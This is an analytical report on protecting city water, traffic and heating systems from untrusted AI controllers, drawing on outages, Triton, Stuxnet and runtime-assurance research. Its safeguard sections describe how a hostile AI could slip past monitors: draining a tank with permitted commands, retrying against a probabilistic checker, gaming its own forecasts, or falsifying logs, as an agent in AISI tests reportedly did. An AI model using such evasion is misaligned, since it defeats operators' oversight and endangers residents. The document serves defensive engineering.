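A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The outage put out traffic signals at major junctions, closed shops and disrupted public transport. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis then stopped in the street, some in the middle of junctions.

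Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask the company to confirm that a move is safe. The company says in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. That figure probably counts each car's crossing separately, since one junction can delay many cars.

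The company told Newsday that the scale of the power cut had created unusual conditions. A confirmation check that works for one car could easily become a bottleneck when many cars need it at once, which may be what happened here. If so, the event combined both kinds of failure. The fire darkened the signals in a cascade, and the shared software then made many cars stop for the same reason, whereas human drivers at dark junctions decide separately when to go.

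Nobody had compromised these cars. Stopping is usually a sensible safe state for a vehicle that cannot determine what to do, but so many stopped in places where they blocked other people that it became a problem. A city that designs its AI controllers to stop in the same situation should also consider what happens if they all stop at once.

Waymo limited the disruption by suspending its service. *Waymo robotaxis halted during San Francisco power outage* (Moran, 2025) reports that city officials, police officers and fire crews helped direct traffic. About 21,000 customers still had no power on Sunday morning, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), and the utility was still working to restore it on Monday.

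### Berlin, January 2026

The Berlin power cut of 3 January 2026 began with a suspected arson attack on a bridge carrying electricity cables over a canal. Ten medium-voltage and five high-voltage cables failed between 5:44 and 6:26 a.m., leaving about 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses without power, according to a government answer published by Berlin's parliament.

This was a geographic dependency. One fire reached all fifteen cables because they shared a bridge, so they offered less protection than fifteen independent cables would have. A city could likewise mistake two AI controllers for independent backups when both run the same supplier's model or use the same cloud platform.

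*Germany* (Jones, 2026), a report for the broadcaster DW, says that street lights also went out during freezing weather. Hospitals in the area kept treating their inpatients throughout, first on emergency generators and later on a temporary grid supply, according to another answer from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. The fire service knew of no serious medical incident caused by people being unable to reach the emergency number.

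The grid operator limited the harm by rerouting electricity through undamaged parts of its network. This restored power to about 7,000 households by 3:30 a.m. on 4 January, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *after the fire* (2026). Another 4,000 got power back that afternoon, while the operator prioritized several care facilities. The army and the fire service of another German state supplied emergency generators.

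Stromnetz Berlin also asked the reconnected households to use as little electricity as possible and to avoid running washing machines, tumble dryers and home car chargers. This was a logical dependency, because the temporary supply relied partly on people's restraint. All customers had power again by Wednesday 7 January, a day ahead of schedule.

### Whether AI makes cascades more likely

CISA and its partner agencies warn that using AI could bring an "increased risk of cascading failure due to tighter coupling of actions". Two actions are tightly coupled when one follows the other with little time or spare capacity between them. The agencies give no example or measurement to support the warning.

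Part of that reasoning is that problems can escalate faster than operators can respond, as happened in Spain. ENTSO-E found that some generators changed their output so quickly that the effect on voltage was sometimes comparable to switching equipment on or off. It attributes this to how the generators were set up and doesn't mention AI. Still, the case shows that fast automatic adjustments can strain a system that many operators share, and AI controllers could add more of these adjustments.

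AI could also couple services more tightly by using up their reserves. Keeping a water tower full, a spare pump ready and a heating main a few degrees warmer than necessary all costs money. An AI that has to minimise costs may cut back on all three, and this will look like a saving until the power fails and the water and heating systems have less in reserve to keep them running.

But the Spanish case also supports more automation. People were too slow to connect the equipment that could have lowered the voltage, and a reliable automatic controller might have connected it in time. The Portuguese seminar called for more intelligent control systems for a similar reason. AI could therefore raise the risk of a cascade by adding to the strain or lower it by relieving the strain.

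The main argument against the agencies' warning is that separate ownership and local control would contain a failure. A hijacked AI at a water utility usually couldn't control traffic signals, and local equipment can keep working without the wider system, as the Polish wind and solar farms did.

The argument that separate ownership limits the spread of failures is a good one for false commands but weaker for shared dependencies. Portugal's mobile networks had separate owners and still lost power at the same moment. Separate ownership can also make recovery harder if the organisations haven't planned together. Participants in the Portuguese seminar wanted a single national plan covering energy, communications, water, health and transport.

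On this evidence, a compromised AI is more likely to disrupt several city services through a shared supplier than through a long cascade that starts in one of them. The agencies are most concerned where AI reduces reserves. A city can check for that fairly easily by comparing the water levels in its towers before and after the AI took over the pumps.

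## Which limits hold when the AI cannot be trusted

Checking the water towers could reveal that an AI was running down a city's reserves, but it wouldn't stop the AI. The city can test a safeguard meant to prevent such harm by assuming that every output of the AI is hostile. If the safeguard would still work, the city doesn't need to predict whether the cause will be a hacker, a faulty gauge or a misplaced decimal point. The table ranks seven safeguards by this test, strongest first.

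| Safeguard | Example | What a hostile AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical protection | Overflow pipe, spring-loaded relief valve | Cause any harm the device wasn't built to prevent |
| Hardwired interlock | Float switch that cuts a pump's power | Cause harm that the switch can't detect |
| Independent safety system | Separate controller that cuts off a boiler's fuel | Provoke needless shutdowns |
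| Program locked by a physical key | PLC that accepts a new program only after someone turns a key | Send any bad setpoint that the program allows |
| Separate checker | Computer that rejects setpoints outside set limits | Do harm slowly within the limits, or exploit the checker's mistakes |
| One-way data link | Advisory AI that receives readings but can't send anything back | Give people bad advice |
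| Monitoring software that the AI can influence | Log or dashboard that the AI helps to write | Hide what it is doing |

The ranking is a judgement, and poor maintenance can upset it. A relief valve that has rusted shut is worse than a good checker.

### Protection that takes no commands

Mechanical protection is the clearest example of a limit that holds, because an AI has no way to send it a command. Hardwired interlocks, such as the conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet, are a little weaker because they need power, wiring and a working sensor, and a technician who bypasses one during a repair may forget to reconnect it.

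Both kinds of protection are narrow. An overflow pipe does nothing for a tank that is nearly empty, and no spring or float can detect whether a red light is too long for the traffic. Some dangers depend on several measurements at once. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, note that engineers can handle some of these with relay logic, which uses electrical switches instead of a program. Relay logic carries less risk of a cyberattack than a computer does.

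A second copy of the same equipment does not protect against an AI controller that cannot be trusted. NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. Two identical PLCs, for example, would both obey the same false command. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that AI components can also share design faults, and it recommends backups that use different methods or sensors.

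### The safety system and the refinery

A safety instrumented system is a separate control system whose only job is to bring a process to a safe state. It has its own sensors, controller and means of stopping the equipment. If the AI that runs a boiler drives up the pressure, the safety system cuts off the fuel. A hostile AI could still cause shutdowns by repeatedly pushing the boiler to its limit, but it couldn't make the boiler burst that way.

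A safety system can limit a compromised controller only if the two really are separate. The safety system is usually a computer, not a mechanical part like a spring, so attackers may be able to break into it. In 2017 they broke into one at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia, using malware that researchers call Triton. There is no sign that AI was involved.

The attackers started in the office network and moved through the operational network to the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of one alleged attacker, an employee of a Russian state research institute. The indictment alleges that the malware was meant to make the plant run unsafely while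 appearing normal. These allegations are not court findings, although the US government has also publicly blamed the institute.

The malware contained bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and brought the plant to a safe state. There were two automatic emergency shutdowns, according to the indictment. The refinery lost production but suffered no physical damage. Its support staff didn't recognise the first failures as a cyberattack, and Jeffries and colleagues report that the company called in cybersecurity specialists only after the failures recurred.

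Several things that should have kept the safety system separate had failed:

- The refinery had not properly separated the safety network from its other networks, according to Jeffries and colleagues.
- The control system and the safety system shared engineering computers, according to Mostia (2018), in *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*, an engineer's message to a mailing list on system safety.
- Someone had left a physical key on the safety controller in the position that allows reprogramming. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, gives this account in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*.

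Schneider had a reason to blame its customer's habits, since its own product also had security flaws. But ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, confirms that the malware needed both access to the safety network and the key in the programming position. Turning the key out of that position would have blocked this malware even after the attackers had reached the network.

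Lee of Dragos said in Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* that the "logical next step" would be to attack a plant's controls and its safety system together. A weakness shared by both systems can make them much more likely to fail together. Suppose attackers take over a plant's normal controls once in ten years on average, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, they happen together about once in 10,000 years (10 × 1,000). But if one attack in 20 also disables the safety system, they happen together about once in 200 years (10 × 20).

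A utility could recreate the refinery's mistake with an AI. It might let the AI adjust the safety system's limits to avoid nuisance shutdowns, or let one supplier update both the AI and the safety system through the same connection. It might also connect both to a single pressure gauge, so that one false reading affects both. The safest rule is to give the AI no account on the safety network. If the AI needs readings from the safety system, the FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which only lets data out.

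### A key that locks the program

Many ordinary PLCs have a similar key. After the July 2026 attacks on water utilities, the FBI and EPA told operators to keep it in the "run" position, which blocks unauthorised changes to the controller's program, configuration and built-in software. Operators should turn it only for an update and then turn it back.

A physical key protects well against one kind of harm. An AI that sends commands over the network can't turn the key, so it can't rewrite the rules the PLC uses to reject bad commands. Some controllers have a software version of the key, which doesn't give this protection if the AI, or anyone using its account, can operate it.

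The key locks the PLC's program, but the PLC must still accept setpoints in normal operation, so the protection is only as good as the limits in that program. Locking a program that allows a storage tank to run dry preserves that mistake. It would also preserve sabotage, so the FBI and EPA tell operators to check the program before they lock it.

Somebody has to visit the site for every update, so a utility with dozens of pumping stations will be tempted to leave the keys in the position that allows reprogramming, as the refinery did. The FBI recommends checking the keys regularly and having an alarm that shows whenever a safety controller can be reprogrammed.

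### A checker between the AI and the pump

A locked program with narrow limits is safe but leaves an AI little to do. Runtime assurance is a more flexible method in which a simple, trusted system checks an untrusted controller's commands while the equipment is running. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a design for process control, which is close to what a waterworks or heating plant needs. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

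The design combines the AI with a monitor and a backup controller. The backup is usually a simple set of rules that engineers have verified, though it runs the equipment less efficiently than the AI.

1. The AI proposes a command, such as a lower pump flow.
2. The monitor reads the state of the equipment from its own sensors.
3. It calculates whether the backup could still keep the equipment within its safety limits after the command had taken effect.
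4. If so, it passes the command to the pump.
5. If not, it blocks the command, and the backup takes control while it can still recover.
6. The AI gets control back only when the equipment meets a condition that engineers have set in advance.

The third step matters most because equipment can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the edge of a smaller region, from which the backup can always recover. *Certified Control* (2021) calls this the recovery region and adds that designers must isolate the monitor from the main controller and give it the power to veto commands.

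The method has worked in a fighter aircraft, with a human pilot in place of the AI. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A runtime assurance system predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, without needing information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

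Hobbs and colleagues say that a properly verified system of this type is safe whatever the main controller does. A city's supplier could therefore retrain its AI every month without anyone having to verify the monitor again. Testing alone can't guarantee safety, because a learning-based controller will meet situations its testers didn't foresee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime checks for the same reason.

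However, the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the equipment. If a pump has worn out or a pipe has narrowed, the monitor may calculate that the backup can recover when it can't. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance should add to an operator's confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

Each system also needs its own rule for when to switch to the backup. A rule for a storage tank would be useless at a road junction, so a city can't buy one monitor for everything. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the backup is too complicated to verify in advance, checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of its case studies, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still kept groups of F-16s from colliding.

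There appears to be no public account of a city running its pumps, signals or heating behind a full Simplex design. Most published examples come from aircraft, robots and vehicles. Water should be easier in one way, because a tank's level changes over hours, while an aircraft can be lost in seconds.

### Draining a tank with permitted commands

A checker needs to do more than limit each command. Suppose a town's full water tank holds 5,000 cubic metres (m³), and the town wants to keep at least 2,000 m³ for fires and breakdowns. The town uses 800 m³ an hour. The checker lets the AI set the pumps to any flow from 500 to 1,000 m³ an hour and change it by up to 100 at a time.

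The AI cuts the flow from 800 to 500 m³ an hour in three permitted steps, so the tank loses 300 m³ an hour, and the AI never refills it. The cuts look normal because a utility may let its tanks fall while electricity is expensive and refill them at night.

time to reach the reserve = (5,000 − 2,000) ÷ 300 = 10 hours

Every command was within the limits, so the checker would reject none of them, even as the tank emptied over 16 hours and 40 minutes.

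The checker also needs a limit on the level. If it acts only when the tank reaches 2,000 m³, it will act too late, for the same reason that the car hits the wall. Suppose the backup needs two hours to restore the flow because the treatment plant can't speed up at once. The level at which it has to take over is:

switching level = reserve + greatest hourly loss × hours the backup needs

With these figures, the switching level is 2,000 + 300 × 2 = 2,600 m³. A careful engineer would assume a loss greater than 300, since a fire or a burst main could raise demand at any time. If demand might reach 1,000 m³ an hour, the loss would be 500 and the switching level would rise to 3,000 m³.

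A third limit covers accumulated change. For example, the checker could hand control to the backup whenever the tank has lost a net 1,000 m³ within 24 hours.

| Limit | When the backup takes over | Water in the tank then | Water two hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each command only | Never | – | – |
| Level of 2,000 m³ | After 10 hours | 2,000 m³ | 1,400 m³ |
| Level of 2,600 m³ | After 8 hours | 2,600 m³ | 2,000 m³ |
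| Net loss of 1,000 m³ in 24 hours | After 3 hours 20 minutes | 4,000 m³ | 3,400 m³ |

The limit on accumulated change acts much sooner, but it can't replace the limit on the level. An AI that lost 900 m³ every day would never trigger the limit on accumulated change, but would break into the reserve on the fourth day. Having both limits also helps if a stuck level gauge defeats the level limit, because the checker can still work out the accumulated loss from the flow meters.

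The same problem affects settings that an AI adjusts in small steps. Suppose a checker lets an AI raise a chemical dose by no more than 2% at a time. After 35 such steps the dose has doubled (1.02^35 ≈ 2.0), which takes just under three hours if the AI raises it every five minutes. A fixed maximum dose prevents this, and so does a limit on how far the dose may move from the last value a person approved.

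*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses a related problem in driverless vehicles. It argues that most checks of this kind look for immediate dangers such as collisions. Its own check also considers whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its journey with its remaining budget. An equivalent check for a water tank would test whether tonight's command leaves enough water for tomorrow morning.

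### Repeated attempts and missing information

A checker that judges commands by statistics has another weakness. Suppose it wrongly accepts a dangerous command 5% of the time. If a hostile AI can try again after each rejection, and the checker's mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten dangerous commands is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

After 50 attempts the chance is 92%. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. They point out that the AI needs no bad intentions, because many AI systems routinely produce several candidates and use the first one that passes.

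Their remedy is for the checker to decide on all the commands it will permit before it sees the AI's proposal. If none of them is dangerous, it doesn't matter how often the AI tries. The flow range in the tank example works like this, although the checker has to narrow it as the tank empties. At 2,600 m³, for instance, it would stop permitting any flow below 800.

Wan and colleagues prove that the risk then no longer depends on which AI is making the proposals, even if someone replaces it with a hostile one halfway through. Two of their conditions are easy to break in practice:

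- The AI must have no other route to the equipment. A forgotten account in the control room software or a supplier's maintenance link would be enough to break this rule.
- The permitted set must not depend on anything the AI supplies. If the checker used the AI's own forecast of water demand, a hostile AI could forecast a quiet night and so win permission to drain the tank.

Small risks also add up over time. A checker that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If its guarantee allows up to a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous mistake in the permitted set at each decision, the risk can reach 2.9% a day, which is far too high for a water supply. This favours simple fixed rules over a checker that is itself a statistical model. With fixed rules, the main remaining uncertainty is whether the sensors are right.

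No checker can fully solve that last problem. If a level gauge shows 4,000 m³ whether the tank is nearly full or nearly empty, and there is no other instrument, the checker has to treat the two cases alike. If it permits the AI to lower the water in 90% of the cases where that is safe, it will also permit it in at least 90% of the cases where it isn't. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the trade-off eases as the instruments get better at distinguishing the two cases. Their paper is an early draft, and the result is mathematical, so it doesn't measure how often real checkers fail. But it suggests that a second level gauge, which the AI can't alter, may help more than cleverer checking software.

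### One-way links and monitoring software

An AI that only gives advice can work from exported data. CISA recommends sending that data out through a one-way link, with a holding area where staff can audit it. Some of these links enforce the direction physically, for example with an optical cable that has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so the AI's output cannot travel back along it.

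A physical one-way link is as strong as a mechanical stop at this one task, but it ranks low because an operator may still act on bad advice, such as a recommendation to let the tank's water level fall all night. The link also can't protect a city that wants its AI to adjust signals or pumps automatically, since such an AI has to send commands.

Monitoring is the least reliable limit when the AI can influence the monitoring software, as it can if it writes its own log, sorts the alarms before staff see them, or predicts the "normal" values against which the software compares readings. A hostile AI could then make a falling tank level look like ordinary evening use, much as an agent in AISI's tests disguised its own activity. Monitoring that is separate from the AI is much better. A log that the AI can add to but not change, on a computer it has no other access to, is good evidence of what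 the AI did. But even that log only records the harm unless a person or another system acts on it.

CISA suggests that, as operators gain experience, their software can move from fixed thresholds to detecting unusual behaviour. This could catch faults that a fixed limit would miss, such as a slow drift in a gauge. But it could also miss a hostile AI that learned to stay within its usual pattern, so operators should add it to the fixed limits rather than replace them.

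### What the limits cost

Operators have good reasons to complain about limits. A limit that is too tight loses the savings they bought the AI for, and a false alarm can interrupt a service that was working well. MeriTalk reported that Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate warned at an industry event that an automatic response to a suspected attack might cut off clean water to a military base. A checker that made a decision every five minutes and raised a false alarm once in 10,000 decisions would interrupt the AI about once every five weeks.

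The margin in the tank raises pumping costs because it reduces the volume the AI can use to shift pumping to cheaper hours. Without a margin, the AI could use the 3,000 m³ above the reserve. With the switching level at 2,600 m³, it can use 2,400 m³, a fifth less. If the utility could restore the flow in one hour instead of two, the switching level would fall to 2,300 m³ and the AI would regain half of the lost volume. A faster backup would therefore improve safety and reduce the cost of the margin.

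*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) applies the same idea to mobile robots. The untrusted controller can act more freely when engineers can accurately map the region from which the backup can recover, because a rough map requires a wider margin. The researchers adjust the region to the current situation and choose among several backups, which gives the untrusted controller more room. Their design remained safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

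The checker can also correct an unsafe command and leave the AI in charge, which is gentler than switching it off. If the AI commands a flow of 500 m³ an hour and the lowest safe value is 800, the checker can send 800 to the pumps. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that work this way, changing each command as little as possible. Jäger and colleagues warn that such filters can make the controls switch rapidly back and forth, which would be bad for a large pump.

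Another option is to show the AI which commands the checker will accept, so that it rarely proposes one that fails. Wan and colleagues' guarantee already covers an AI that knows which commands are permitted, so this does not reduce safety. *Synergistic Simplex* mentions an earlier design that passes some information from the safe controller to the complex one for the same purpose.

To address Dimachkie's worry, the backup for a water supply should normally keep the water flowing. It can return the pumps to a fixed schedule, so a needless switch to the backup may do no more than raise the town's electricity bill slightly. An operator should save automatic stops for dangers worse than losing the service, such as a boiler about to burst, because a needless stop could leave people without water. The refinery's shutdowns were expensive too, but they exposed malware that could have killed people.

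These limits also make the AI less useful. On a road where the AI improves on a well-timed fixed plan by only a few per cent, a cautious checker might remove most of that gain. The city would then do better to keep the fixed plan than to loosen the checker.

### A separate identity for each service

Each of these safeguards protects one service, so an AI with authority over several could do harm that no single safeguard would detect. It could let the water level in the tank fall and shorten the green time on the road to the pumping station, while staying within the limits for both. Neither service's checker monitors the other service. As in the tank problem, permitted steps add up to harm, but here they add up across services instead of over time.

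A single checker that watched everything would need an accurate model of the city's water network, roads and heating system together, and it would be far harder to verify than a rule about one tank. It would also be a single point of failure.

The simpler answer is to limit what each AI can do through the account it uses to log in and send commands. If the water AI's account has no rights over traffic signals, then a stolen password, a planted instruction or a bad update to that AI can't change the signals. Staff could also block the water AI's account without disturbing the signals.

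At the event that MeriTalk covered, Justin Chin of Ping Identity, which sells identity software, recommended gateways that examine every transaction. A gateway that only confirms who sent a command would let a hostile command through, because the compromised AI is using its own valid account. The city needs the gateway to keep the water AI out of the traffic system, but it also needs the checker to stop that AI from emptying the tank.

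Separation makes coordination harder, but coordination does not require shared authority. A utility such as HOFOR, which supplies both water and heating, might save energy by planning the two together, and a repair crew would benefit if the water company's AI could clear its route. The water AI can send the traffic centre a request for a clear route, which the traffic centre can treat like any other outside message, subject to its own limits. A hostile water AI could then make false requests, but it could obtain only what the traffic centre would grant an honest one.

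Separate accounts offer less protection if the same supplier runs the AI behind each of them, since one corrupted update could reach them all. A city can reduce the risk by using different suppliers, or at least by installing each update in one service and waiting before installing it in the next. Staggering updates costs almost nothing, but it only helps if the fault appears during the wait, and a saboteur could program it to appear later.

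## Whether people can notice, disconnect the AI and take over

If a fault gets past the automatic limits, the city's staff have to notice it, act before it does serious harm, and run the service without the AI until someone has repaired it. A utility may do one of these well and another badly. In Braham, Minnesota, workers took manual control of the water plant's pump fairly quickly, but only after an operator had arrived and found it already stopped.

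### Falsified displays

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of sabotage hidden from operators by false readings. It targeted the PLCs that ran gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Ralph Langner, a security consultant who analysed the code, reports in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that one version raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and a later one changed their speed. During the pressure attack, the worm replayed 21 seconds of normal sensor readings in a loop. The operators saw nothing wrong, and the alarms did not trigger because the alarm software relied on the same readings.

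The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Centrifuges of that type broke fairly often anyway, so the losses didn't immediately look like sabotage.

To deceive staff as the Stuxnet malware did, a compromised AI would need some influence over what they see, as well as the ability to send commands to equipment such as a pump. It has that influence if it sorts their alarms, summarises the night's events or fills in values between sensors. Helsinki's heating model, for example, estimates temperatures and flows in the city's network, and an operator could easily mistake such an estimate on a screen for a measurement.

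The best defence is a gauge that the AI can't alter, such as a dial on the pipe, a glass tube on the side of a tank or a depth scale on the wall beside a gate. Vibration, temperature and voltage readings, which CISA and its partners mention, can serve the same purpose. A worker can also hear that a pump has stopped, even if the screen shows it running.

Operators can also catch false readings by comparing them with one another. If the display shows a steady tank level while the meters show 500 m³ an hour coming in and 800 going out, at least one of them is wrong. But a replay like Stuxnet's would pass this check, because old readings from the same moment agree with one another. At least one reading has to come from an instrument the attacker can't reach, perhaps the electricity meter on the pump.

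Someone also has to look often enough. In the earlier example of a tank that an AI drained with permitted commands, the tank held 3,000 m³ above its reserve, lost 300 m³ an hour and needed two hours to recover. The longest safe gap between readings is:

longest gap = volume above the reserve ÷ hourly loss − hours to recover

This gives 3,000 ÷ 300 − 2 = 8 hours, so one independent reading per shift would be just enough. With only one reading a day, the tank would be empty well before the next reading.

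Many industrial organisations are slower than that. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that respondents to the SANS Institute's 2026 survey detected 41% of cyber incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. The SANS Institute had put the 2025 figure at "nearly half", so the decline may be smaller than reported.

A blank screen is less dangerous than one that shows false readings, because everybody notices a blank screen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations* (2026) describes an attack that disabled the servers running the SCADA software but never touched the devices controlling the equipment. The operators knew they had a problem, but they could neither see nor command their plant until someone rebuilt the servers.

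### Whether there is time to act

Whether noticing does any good depends on how quickly the physical process moves. The table uses examples from earlier sections.

| Event | Time before serious trouble | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| A valve shuts too fast in a long pipe | Seconds | Nothing |
| A sewage pump stops in dry weather | About 8 minutes | Restart it from the control room, if the controls still work |
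| A signal gives a busy road too little green | About 37 minutes | Restore the old timing, if someone notices |
| A poorly insulated building loses its heat at −5°C | About 12 hours to reach 15°C | Send a crew to the plant |
| A town's supply pump stops with a full tower | 25 hours | Send a crew, find a spare pump, ask people to save water |

The sewage pump shows how a response can take too long. Suppose an alarm takes 2 minutes to reach an operator, who needs 5 minutes to decide that it is real. A worker then drives for 20 minutes and takes 3 more to start the pump by hand, so the whole response takes half an hour. With sewage arriving at 20 litres a second, the station would need 36 m³ of spare space to hold what arrives in that time (20 × 60 × 30 = 36,000 litres), but it has only 10 m³.

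The utility needs a larger chamber or a float switch that starts a second pump, because faster driving can't close that gap. If the operator can restart the pump remotely, 7 minutes is just fast enough in dry weather but far too slow in a storm.

Most recorded responses are slower than this hypothetical one. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant began restoring its controllers about half an hour after the attackers stopped them, which CERT Polska considered quick. Clayton County's crews took about three hours to restore water pressure. That is reasonable for a water main at one in the morning, but a sewage chamber would have overflowed long before then.

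### How automation wears down skill

People also respond more slowly if they are out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people do it badly or unreliably. They leave people with the parts they couldn't automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

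Bainbridge thought that people were poorly suited to both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Even a well-motivated person can't pay proper attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. An operator who hasn't been controlling the plant also lacks an up-to-date picture of its condition. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants often came in early to get a feel for the process before they had to make decisions about it.

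An automatic system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks, the controller runs the pump harder, and the pressure looks normal until the pump reaches its limit. The operator then has to take over when the situation is already unusual and simple habits won't help. Bainbridge concluded from this that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in operator training.

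Conventional automation can cause the same problems, and a utility that automated its pumps decades ago may already have lost its manual skills. AI probably makes them worse in one respect, because operators understand less of what the plant is doing and why when a controller picks a new value every few minutes for reasons nobody can easily explain. Advisory systems do less damage to operators' skills. Boston's engineers, for example, still judge every proposed timing change themselves, so they stay in practice.

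Often only a few people have the necessary skills. In the 2026 SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create a severe operational risk. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that isn't practical. A water company could fairly easily let operators run one pump by hand, but manual control of a junction at rush hour would be harder to justify to drivers.

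### Ukraine's grid in 2015

Manual operation has restored a large public service before. On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to a 2016 alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's cyber emergency response team for industrial control systems. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) links the outage to ELECTRUM, the group that Lee of Dragos also blames for the attack on Polish wind and solar farms ten years later.

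The attack was easy to notice, since some operators could see the attackers using their screens, but it was hard to stop from the control room. The attackers also damaged the communication equipment at substations, so the companies couldn't close the breakers again remotely. Technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours.

Restoring power depended on breakers that still worked by hand and on staff who knew how to use them. When ICS-CERT published its alert two months later, the power was on, but the companies were still running with reduced capabilities, and people were doing work that the control system used to do.

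### How long people can keep going

In the SANS Institute's annual survey of industrial security, only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Christopher (2026) presented the survey on 10 November in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, cited the figure that month, according to The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

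In a SANS survey of 696 practitioners, 15% said their critical processes were fully capable of sustaining safe production in manual mode, without central control software, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% did not know.

How worrying the "did not know" answers are depends on who gave them. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, which would make their uncertainty alarming. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) calls them IT and security professionals, who may not know whether a pump crew can run the controls by hand, even when it can. The survey covers industry in general, so 15% isn't an estimate for city utilities.

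SANS put a similar question to a smaller group of security leaders. All of them expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the office network, 38% indefinitely and 62% temporarily on manual controls. It seems unlikely that they are all right when so few practitioners are sure. Earlier, in 2023, 56% of organisations told SANS that they had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual running, but even a practised plan can fail within days if there aren't enough staff to carry it out.

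Losing an AI is less severe than the situation SANS asked about, because a waterworks can normally keep using its SCADA software and PLCs, so nobody has to turn valves by hand. The 15% figure matters when staff also can't trust the rest of the control system, for example because the AI could rewrite control logic or an intruder used it to reach other machines.

Security agencies want operators to prepare for much more than 48 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks them to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports the same target in the revised guidance of July 2026. An isolated plant can still run automatically on its own computers, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that isolation will force some manual work because systems stop exchanging data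 with one another.

Plymouth, Minnesota, had 16 affected sites in July 2026. If each needed a half-hour visit every four hours, including the drive, two crews would have to be on duty at all times (16 × 30 ÷ 240 = 2). With eight-hour shifts, that is 12 crew shifts over 48 hours and 540 over 90 days. Most towns could cover 48 hours by paying overtime, but few could cover 90 days without hiring people or borrowing them from neighbouring towns, which would need their own crews in a regional attack.

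Recovery can easily take longer than two days. The SANS Institute found in 2025 that organisations needed more than a month to fully remedy almost one in five incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the longest shutdown in the 2026 survey lasted a year.

### From revoking access to reconnecting

Staff will act faster if they have agreed on the order of steps beforehand. The sequence below draws on the agencies' advice and on what went wrong in earlier incidents.

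1. Revoke the AI's authority. Staff block the account it uses to send commands and any other account it could reach. They also restore the last approved setpoints, because a PLC will go on holding the AI's last value after the AI has gone.
2. Isolate its connections, including the cloud link, the supplier's remote access and any mobile modem at the sites.
3. Move each service to its safe state, the condition its equipment should fall back to when control is lost.
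4. Run the service locally, from site panels or from controllers that staff have reason to trust, and check it with independent gauges.
5. Preserve evidence. Staff copy the logs, the PLC programs, the AI model and its recent inputs before they wipe or reload anything.
6. Check the control logic and the backups. The FBI and EPA tell operators to compare the running program with a known good copy and to make sure that a backup contains no malicious logic before restoring it.
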